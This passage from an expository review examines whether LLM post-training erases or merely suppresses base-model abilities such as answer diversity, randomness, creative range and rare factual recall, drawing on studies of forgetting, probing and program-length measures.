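Wrong answers can also be useful if they are wrong in different ways. In majority voting, a user draws several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the final Think model's only from 93% to 93.4%. The base model probably gained more because its mistakes were scattered over many numbers while its correct answers agreed. Karouzos and colleagues credit diversity among correct answers instead, but two different correct solutions count as the same vote. Even with voting, the base model scored 13 points below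 the Think model, so few users would choose it for this purpose.

### How diversity can survive when coverage falls

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, although Yue and colleagues found that RLVR models solve fewer problems than their base models over many attempts. These results are compatible because average distance depends mainly on the answers a model gives often, while pass@256 can depend entirely on a correct answer it gives 1% of the time.

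Suppose only 1% of a model's answers to a problem use a method that works, and these answers are twice as far from the rest as the rest are from one another. If training eliminates the method, the average distance between answers falls by about 2%, but pass@256 for that problem falls from 92% to zero. Diversity can also disappear while coverage stays full, as when a model gives a single correct answer to every problem.

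Sixteen samples are also too few to test for the losses that Yue and colleagues describe. A solution that a model produces 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of sets of 16 samples. With 16 samples per problem, the RL-Zero models solved between 51.6% and 57.8% of the geometry problems, compared with 50.3% for the base model. That doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models pulled ahead only with many more samples.

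The 93% may also be so high because the training changed these models very little on the tasks tested. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero models got between 49.8% and 61.0% right on a single attempt, around the base model's 56.0%. The main exception is a model that trained for longer on code and rose from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. The distance among all its answers was slightly larger than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the distance among its correct answers was smaller (0.071 against 0.123). That comparison is shaky because the base model solved so few problems, but it shows how variety can rise overall while falling among valid answers.

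All the main results use one temperature, 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Karouzos and colleagues found that the lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, far less than the 62% lost in the first stage of Think training. They don't report the effect on the post-trained models, so the study doesn't show how much diversity a higher temperature would have restored.

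### Stories

The idea that only rare behaviour disappears is harder to defend for creative writing. Given a story prompt, the base model produced 16 stories with a Vendi score of 6.9, the highest of any task. The final Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6.

If the base model had chosen among seven equally likely kinds of story, each kind would have had a 14% chance of appearing in any one sample and only an 8% chance of being absent from all 16. A loss that shows up in 16 samples is therefore mostly a loss of things the model used to do routinely.

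The new stories were apparently better. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all the variety and won about half their comparisons, as expected of models that weren't trained to write stories. But each comparison used only one story from each model, so the win rates don't account for how closely a model's next 15 stories resemble the first.

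*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) supports the defenders here. It measured diversity only among outputs that met a quality threshold and found that preference-trained models were more diverse than base or SFT models. The preference-trained models produced more good outputs, though those outputs were no more varied among themselves.

This result, like coverage, depends on how many samples a user draws. Suppose one in ten of a base model's stories is good, and the good ones are spread evenly over 20 kinds. Suppose also that a trained model's stories are all good but are of only five kinds. In 16 attempts, the base model will produce one or two good stories, and the trained model will probably produce all five of its kinds. In 1,000 attempts, the base model will produce about 100 good stories and almost certainly cover all 20 kinds. The base model is therefore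 better for an editor willing to read a thousand stories, but not for someone who wants just one.

There is no answer key for fiction, so Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used human writing as the standard. They took 3,353 human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing site, cut each off at four points, and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue it. For the *New Yorker* stories, they found:

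| | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Post-training seems to have removed both error and valid variety in style. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, and few readers would miss most of the excess. SFT brought the variation down to slightly below the human level. DPO then reduced it to about half the human level, which can't be explained as removing excess. The variation between a model's five continuations of the same opening also fell, to about 40% of the base model's after DPO and RLVR, so the effect doesn't come merely from comparing one model with many authors.

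Emotion changed in a similar way. About 20% of the human sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Training overshot the human level, as Li and colleagues say, but the final model ended up closer to that level than the base model had been, not further away as they claim. The share of emotionally neutral sentences also overshot, rising from 13% to 45%, when the human figure was 29%.

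The final model also adapted less to the story it was continuing. Among human authors, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least intense of the three collections, compared with 3.3 points among the final model's continuations. A calm continuation of a tense story is less faithful to it, even if the prose is good.

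Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse. They also changed how they prompted the model between the base and SFT stages, so they can't attribute the narrowing there to training alone. The further narrowing at DPO doesn't have this problem.

Methods that protect diversity during post-training may protect only the kinds that researchers measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) tracked the emotional arc of stories and the type of opening, which measures of wording or overall similarity can miss. Both became less varied even when the training method was supposed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the reward contains slight, unintended preferences for certain patterns, which training amplifies. In GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, a small difference in reward between two good answers was similarly enough to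 eliminate one of them.

### Larger models lose more

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. It found that larger models lost more variety in their stories. If the lost variety were mainly error, one might expect larger models to lose less, since a better base model has fewer errors to remove.

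Springer and colleagues had each model write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled every story with one word for each of eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the entropy of these labels served as the measure of variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting the trend in tuned models.

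Prompts that asked for variety, such as a request for several different stories at once, narrowed the diversity gap between base and tuned models but didn't close it. The trend with model size was less consistent. When the tuned Llama models wrote several stories at once, the diversity of the stories stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

The labels don't show whether a story is any good, so the larger base models could in principle have produced a wider range of bad stories. Springer and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation, which is that a fine-tuning dataset covers far fewer subjects than the pretraining data and a larger model fits it more closely. Across their training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced the variety further.

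Their analysis also gives an exact meaning to the claim that post-training selects a format. Let x be a prompt, y a response and z the content of the response, such as its subject and plot. The probability of a response is then

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every possible content, R is how the model chooses what to write about, and Q is how it writes about it. If post-training only selected a format, it would change Q and leave R alone. Ordinary SFT trains on whole responses, so it changes both, and R takes on the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning data.

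To keep R fixed, Springer and colleagues pretrained models on documents preceded by short descriptions of their content. During post-training, they let the model learn from the responses but not from the descriptions. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base. The method requires different pretraining, so it can't restore diversity to an existing model. But it shows that a model can learn to follow instructions while keeping most of its range of subjects, which makes it hard to argue that the range had to be removed because it was error.

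### Tasks where no single answer is wrong

When a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, any number in that range is a valid answer, and the model fails only if it gives some numbers too often. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 such numbers from each of several versions of Llama 3.1. The base models produced a fairly even spread. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were about ten times or more as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Adjusting the temperature didn't remove the problem.

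The base models' most common number was also 7, so post-training exaggerated an existing preference. This is close to pure sharpening, but it destroys the ability because the other ten numbers were just as good. It also suppresses common behaviour, since an even spread would give each number a 9% chance.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models used the whole range more evenly. Three of the four 70-billion-parameter versions were closer to a uniform spread than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. The post-trained models most often produced a sequence with no repeats, which a truly random process would do only about 0.15% of the time. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process would. So the post-trained models could still give every number, but their sequences no longer resembled random ones.

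Games of bluff make the cost easier to see. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability of each possible move and always countered the likeliest. These are the 70-billion-parameter models' scores, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
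| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Producing random numbers is an ability that base models have more of, and no test that grades answers one at a time would reveal its loss. Few users will miss it, because a model can call a program to get a random number. In the single-number test, the 70-billion-parameter models, including the base models, were less random than the 8-billion ones, so the growth in variety with size that Springer and colleagues found in stories doesn't extend to every task.

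West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest with the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions. People compared pairs of four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. It won on overall preference for one topic, although its typical poem ranked near the bottom.

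People's preferences among the poems correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Fifteen poems on each of four topics are too few to support firm conclusions about poetry. But preference training relies on the same kind of judgement, and if annotators generally choose the pleasant poem, training will make original poems rarer even when annotators can recognise their originality.

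## Whether rare facts are erased or only harder to recall

A lost fact would count against the hypothesis more than a lost style, because the choice of a format can't explain why a fact is gone. If a base model could give the birthplace of a provincial official and nothing recovers it after post-training, then post-training did more than select a format.

To test this directly, researchers would ask a base model and its aligned version about the same rare facts, then try to recover whatever the aligned version missed. Few such tests seem to exist. Researchers who compare models before and after fine-tuning usually sort facts by how accurately the base model answered questions about them, which overlaps with rarity but isn't the same. Those who separate rare facts from popular ones tend to test only finished models. The evidence on rare facts is therefore mostly indirect.

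### What learning new facts does to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on factual questions. They sorted the facts beforehand by asking the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. A fact was highly known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and unknown if neither those answers nor 160 random samples were ever right. They then trained on one kind of fact at a time and tested the model on other facts. Its accuracy on highly known facts, in percent, was:

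| Facts used for fine-tuning | Training stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known facts wrong. These were the facts it had known best, so the result is evidence against the view that only low-probability behaviour disappears. Accuracy on weakly known facts, which the base model produced only occasionally, rose from 6.5% at early stopping to 12.2% at the end of training, although it was already too low to fall much.

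The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to their results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the training examples are unknown, predicted accuracy is 40.6% after the model learns the known half and falls to 36.4% after it also learns the unknown half.

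With a natural mix of facts, the model lost only 2.5 points on highly known facts even after 50 epochs, so the worst result comes from an extreme training setup. The study also didn't try to recover the missing facts, which may have been suppressed rather than erased. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in its review of earlier work, describes how learning new facts can make their answers more probable where they don't belong. The model can then give a wrong answer while still storing the right one.

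*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single epoch can be enough to lower recall. Five Llama models were fine-tuned on questions about places. They did best after only 240 examples, and accuracy was up to 14 points lower with 1,920. Like the other study, this one sorted facts by familiarity and did not test rare ones separately. Both studies trained models on factual questions, whereas alignment data consist largely of instructions and conversations, which may disturb stored facts less.

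### Recall that collapses and comes back

A large drop in recall can be due almost entirely to suppression. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on biographies of half of them and on answering questions about the same people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

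To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. The biographies were invented, so nothing in one half would reveal a birthday in the other. Accuracy on the second half recovered to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after 150 steps, and to 96% when they did so at the end of training. They call the earlier loss spurious forgetting because, in their view, the model had kept the knowledge but lost "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

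The remaining 4% may be real loss. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an account of how the reversible and the lasting parts arise. They treat each fact as a link between a key (its subject) and a value (its answer), and write the key for fact i as

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a component that all the keys share, e is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. A training step on new facts moves the model's internal representation of every old fact by roughly −α times the average error on the new ones. All the old facts therefore move together. If the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, the shift favours those answers and recall of other facts collapses, but the differences between the old facts survive.

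The model can then recover without seeing the old facts again. Transformers rescale each internal representation to a standard size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. Once the model starts learning the new facts individually, the shift interferes with those too, and training reverses it. But training also makes small changes specific to each old fact. These build up and don't reverse, causing a slow, lasting decline that Palit and colleagues call erosion.

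Neither study tested whether rare facts erode first. They might, because a rare fact probably starts with a smaller lead over rival answers. Both studies relied mainly on invented biographies. Palit and colleagues also report restoring old facts in a pretrained language model, but they did not divide the facts by rarity.

### Ranking candidate answers

Retraining can show that a fact survived, but other tests look for the fact without training the model further. The simplest is to offer several answers and check whether the model scores the right one highest. A model may do this even when it would never produce the answer itself, just as people often recognise answers they can't recall.

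Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this into a measure of knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The researchers compared each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. When they scored the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them, the correct answer scored higher in three pairs. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was true and scored it by the probability of "True", the correct answer scored higher in five.

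The team drew 1,000 answers to each of roughly 1,700 questions from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The models' most probable answers were right only 21% of the time, which suggests that many of the facts were obscure, but the researchers did not measure how rare each one was. In every comparison, asking the model to judge answers revealed more knowledge than looking at how likely it was to generate them.

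A high rank for the correct answer is good evidence that the model retains some trace of a fact, but it may not have stored the fact itself. For example, a model asked to name a Japanese novelist's wife could rank the right name highly only because it is Japanese. A low rank is also inconclusive, since another way of scoring the candidates might put the right one first.

### Reading the activations

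*Inside-Out* tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, reveal more than its stated probabilities do. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations for a question and a candidate answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They trained it on questions that weren't in the test, so it couldn't learn the test answers directly.

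The probe ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On the Volvo question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. For 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Resampling alone would have wrongly suggested that those facts were missing.

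In some cases, the probe may be responding to an answer's plausibility rather than to hidden knowledge. Even when the model does store the fact, an ordinary user still can't get it, though a researcher with access to the activations can detect it. More importantly for the hypothesis, all three models had already been instruction-tuned, and the researchers did not compare them with their base models, which might have just as much hidden knowledge.

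Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They recorded each model's activations on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Then they gave the model a false version, with Seattle in place of Paris, and substituted the recorded activations one position at a time. If a substitution switched the model's verdict from false to true, that position carried information relevant to the verdict. The maps of these effects for Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

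The maps look more alike partly because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Similar maps also don't prove that the contents are unchanged. Du and colleagues ran a more informative test by inserting activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently added new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones usable.

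But the maps averaged over many simple statements about cities, number sizes and Spanish translations, so they would hardly change if post-training had erased a few obscure facts.

### Putting the old weights back

Another approach is to reverse some of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Ye and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama 3 8B by how much they had changed and reset the most altered ones to their original values. For the model they had trained on 1,920 facts that the base model didn't know, the results in percent were:

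| Weights reset | Total change reversed | Accuracy on the trained topics | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 82.2 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 92.1 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| 40 | 96.3 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| 60 | 98.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Resetting 40% of the weights raised accuracy on the trained topics by 10.5 points, to about the level the model had reached after only 240 training examples. Most of the change to the weights was therefore unnecessary for answering the questions, and some of it was harmful.

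In the last row, with 98.7% of the change reversed, the model was almost the same as the original base model, which stored many of these facts. It still scored close to zero, most likely because it had stopped giving short answers in the expected form. A model can apparently score almost nothing on a test of facts that it still stores.

If resetting some of a fine-tuned model's weights to their earlier values corrects its errors, the changes to those weights caused the errors. This doesn't show that the missing facts were only suppressed in the fine-tuned model, because restoring the old weights may also restore facts that had been erased. Resetting every weight, for example, would recover all the lost facts whether or not the fine-tuned model still stored them.

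Palit and colleagues made a much narrower change. They restored a pretrained model's recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Changing one direction can add little information about many separate facts, so their result is better evidence that the facts had survived. Their method still requires the original weights, which the makers of closed models don't release.

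### How many rare facts could have been erased

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested rare facts directly, though only in finished models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put them to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. (Asking where a band first played and asking which band first played there are two directions of the same fact.)

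Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages counted as rare, and those from the most-viewed fifth counted as popular. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones without writing out any reasoning first.

The storage figure limits how much post-training could have erased, even without a base model for comparison. If Gemini 3 Pro still stores 94.5% of the rare facts, post-training removed at most 5.5%, and the model may never have learned some of those. This is probably the best evidence against widespread erasure. However, page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appears in pretraining data, and even an unpopular Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a parish record. The limit is also much looser for small models. Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of all facts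 at 1 billion parameters and on 23% at 27 billion, and without the base models nobody can tell how many of those facts it ever knew.

The contrast between storage and recall is less secure than it looks, because the recall test is stricter. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose it passes each task or question 97% of the time for popular facts and 90% of the time for rare ones, and the results are independent. It would appear to store 99.9% of popular facts and 99% of rare ones, but to recall only 89% and 66%. A modest difference in difficulty would therefore produce a small gap in storage and a large one in recall. Real results aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the stricter recall test could account for some of the published gap.

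The effect of reasoning is more convincing. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. The questions didn't require a chain of deduction, so thinking probably helped the models find answers they had already stored.

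### Declining to answer

A model can also score badly on a factual benchmark because it declines to guess. Developers often want this, but many benchmarks count "I don't know" as an error. The score is

share of questions attempted × accuracy on those attempted

Suppose a base model attempts all 100 questions and gets 30 right, while its aligned version attempts 60 and gets 27 right. The score has fallen by three points, but accuracy on attempted questions has risen from 30% to 45%. If the aligned model would get three of the other 40 right when told to guess, it has lost none of the base model's ability to answer these questions.

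Leaving unanswered questions out of the score can instead hide lost knowledge. If the aligned model attempts 40 questions and gets 20 right, its accuracy on attempted questions is 50%, even though it gives ten fewer correct answers than the base model. To distinguish caution from lost knowledge, a researcher has to report correct, wrong and declined answers separately, then prompt the model again to answer the questions it declined.

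Caution can't explain much of the gap that Calderon and colleagues found. They excluded answers that their grader couldn't mark right or wrong, including refusals, but these made up less than 5% of the total. Caution is also unlikely to explain the losses in the two fine-tuning studies, since their training examples always supplied an answer. It is a more plausible explanation for commercial assistants, whose developers may train them to admit uncertainty. Du and colleagues found that post-training changes how models represent refusal, but they studied refusals of harmful requests, which may not work the same way as refusals due to uncertainty. RLVR may even reduce caution, since Tu and colleagues reported that it made models less willing to decline.

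### When reinforcement learning improves recall

Some kinds of post-training make facts easier to recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of models, each made up of an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. On PopQA, a test designed to include rare facts, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B answered 38.6% of questions correctly and the instruction-tuned version 25.2%. The gap narrowed when both were told to recall related facts before answering, with the reasoning version scoring 37.5% and the instruction-tuned version 31.0%. One of the DeepSeek pairs showed almost no difference.

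The two versions of each model went through different training recipes, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, the researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct with GRPO on PopQA facts that never appeared in the text collections they searched and that the model always got wrong. They then tested it on other kinds of facts that appeared often in those collections but that it had also failed to recall.

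Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from zero to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training facts raised it to only 0.96%. These percentages fit 21 and two correct answers on a test of 208 facts. Accuracy reached only 2.4% when the model trained on its own correct answers, collected once at the start, but 9.6% when it generated new answers throughout training, even without the rest of GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from repeated practice at searching for answers. They also report that distilled models often recalled facts less well than reasoning models, and sometimes less well than their own base models.

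The training data didn't contain the test facts, so the 21 recovered answers must have come from what the model had already stored, apart from any lucky guesses. This supports the origin claim and shows that the model had retained facts it couldn't state before the extra training. But the researchers chose the test facts because they were common, and the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would recover rare facts that a base model knew and its aligned version had stopped giving.

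## How much it takes to bring a lost ability back

Researchers have recovered lost abilities by giving the model a short hint, retraining it on related questions, and restoring old weights. These methods differ greatly in how much they require. At the extreme, a developer can recover everything by going back to the base model. It is therefore more useful to ask how much someone has to add to recover an ability than whether it can be recovered.

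Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of short programs, which offers a way to measure how much it takes to bring a lost ability back. They use the measure to study what models gain from training, but it also works for losses.

### The shortest program

A task, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, the frequency of each input and a rule for scoring answers. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is

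C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program that solved 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. It can be much shorter if it may call on a language model whose weights, θ, don't count towards its length. This gives the complexity of the task given the model, written C(T, δ | θ). The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

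I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

On this reading, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex in themselves but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. A program was a Python script plus any data it loaded, and standard software libraries did not count toward its length. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on stored examples, and some added a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The programs used the model itself to compress their stored examples, so text that the model already predicted well took up very little space.

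Without any help, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of that program was probably the script, since the scripts for the prompting and fine-tuning programs are roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes, for anything to do with mathematics. This is far too little to teach a model to solve word problems, so the ability must have come from the weights.

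Raising the same model's score by six more points, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long as the earlier one.

### The objection that more data keeps helping

That rising cost is the basis of the best-known objection. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. They found that the score P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

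P ∝ D^(1/b)

Equivalently, the data needed to reach a score P grows as P^b. If b were 5, raising a score by a tenth would take 61% more examples, and doubling it would take 32 times as many. The curve never levels off, but real scores must, because they can't exceed 100%. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same objection.

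Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the objection assumes a few examples should be enough to reach the highest possible score, whereas their definition lets the required program length depend on the score. A program that scores 72% can be short even if one that scores 95% has to be very long. This is a good answer, but it also shows how little the two sides disagree about. Stored examples add to a program's length, so a curve of score against training data is roughly a curve of score against program length. Raghavendra and colleagues emphasize that the curve keeps climbing, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasize its steep start.

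The restated hypothesis has its own weakness, since it doesn't define how many bits count as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a number and decline to pick one. Two people could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether 151 kilobytes is superficial.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also defends the elicitation view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects). He points out that training on one mathematics dataset kept raising scores up to 14.3 million examples, but most of the improvement came near the beginning. He adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now do better than training on those millions of worked solutions.

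A program that repeats a run of reinforcement learning has to store only the problems and their final answers, because the model writes the solutions itself. None of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe used reinforcement learning, so their estimates of how much information it takes to reach the harder scores may be too high.

### Deep changes can be cheap

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined "superficial" by where a change is made in the model rather than by its length. They froze every layer of Llama 2 except the last, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained an adjustment to that layer to imitate the chat version.

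This eliminated toxic and unsafe answers, as full alignment had, but produced only part of full alignment's gain in mathematics. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. In one example, the modified model set out the right steps for calculating a bakery bill but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial but that reasoning depends on deeper layers.

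Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or 131 million, which take up about 2 billion bits at the usual precision. A prompt of a few thousand bits can bring out reasoning that a change of that size to the last layer can't, because a prompt affects what happens in every layer.

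Where post-training changed a model is a poor guide to how hard a lost ability is to bring back. Narrowed diversity has been reported to be "in the weights", for example, but a user can't tell from this whether a sentence in the prompt would restore the lost diversity. Post-training might alter every layer of a model yet leave an ability recoverable with a one-sentence prompt, or alter a few weights in a way that no prompt can overcome.

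### What post-training does to program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. These are the best scores they could get from the base models, with the length of program each one took:

| Base model | Test | Best score (%) | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6 | 0.6 MB |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5 | 3 MB |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4 | 6.2 GB |

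With the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, barely improved performance. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, post-training cut the program length needed for top performance by a factor of about 500. This is what we would expect on this measure if post-training elicited an existing ability. The base model could already reach a strong score, but only with a large program.

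The SmolLM3 figure probably overstates the effect. The 6.2-gigabyte program is about the size of the model, so it evidently replaces every weight. But the researchers obtained those weights by fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about 4 megabytes. A program that stored the dataset and reran the training would be more than a thousand times shorter, provided the training could be repeated exactly.

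Part of the drop also has a simpler explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. A model already trained for a test needs less help with it. To check how much this mattered, the researchers added two tasks, translation and a test of logical inference.

The post-trained SmolLM3 also scored 82.8% on GSM8K, while the best program got 58.4% from its base model. Post-training therefore supplied something that the short programs did not. A program could still reach the higher score in principle, because it could contain the whole post-trained model.

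### Measuring a loss in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't apply their measure to abilities that post-training weakens, but the step is a natural one. Call the loss on a task the extra program length that the post-trained model needs to reach a given score:

loss = C(T, δ | post-trained) − C(T, δ | base)

This equals the drop in the information that the weights contain about the task. The complexity of the task without any model appears in both information terms and cancels, which helps because nobody can estimate it. A negative loss is a gain, as on GSM8K.

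Suppose a base model gives varied summaries when asked plainly, but its post-trained version gives them only after a 100-word instruction. The loss, measured by the information needed to restore the ability, is the length of that instruction. If the post-trained version instead needs 10,000 training examples, the loss may be millions of bits. Researchers can then measure the loss on a scale from suppression to removal, rather than classify it as one or the other.

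The program needed to recover an ability never has to be longer than the base model plus the program the base model itself needed to perform the task, because it can always include the base model's weights. An ability is gone in any useful sense well before that limit, when the post-trained model needs as long a program as a similar model that never had the ability.

Experiments can show that a lost ability takes few bits to recover, but not that it takes many, because a working program gives only an upper bound on the number needed. The same limit applies to any claim that an ability has been removed. The size of the loss is even less certain, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If the shortest known programs are 5,000 bits for the base model and 50,000 for the post-trained one, the apparent loss is 45,000 bits. A better prompt for the post-trained model could reduce that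 almost to zero, and a better prompt for the base model would raise it. We can safely conclude only that recovery takes at most 50,000 bits.

Unlike coverage and accuracy, the measure distinguishes one loss that affects many items from many separate losses. If post-training has made a model less likely to give obscure facts in general, one instruction might restore thousands of them, and how much it takes doesn't depend on the number of facts. If training has blurred each fact separately, a program has to repair each one, so how much it takes grows with the number. Palit and colleagues' account of forgetting included both kinds of loss, a shared shift that reverses and a slow erosion of individual facts.

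The size of the program needed also depends on what the person already has. Dang and colleagues recovered most of a fine-tuned model's lost coverage by averaging its weights with those of an early checkpoint. For a developer who has kept the checkpoint, the program is a few lines of code and one number, the share to take from each model. A user who has only the finished model would have to include the whole checkpoint, which adds gigabytes. The same goes for recovering facts by returning selected weights to their earlier values.

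### Attempts and sets of answers

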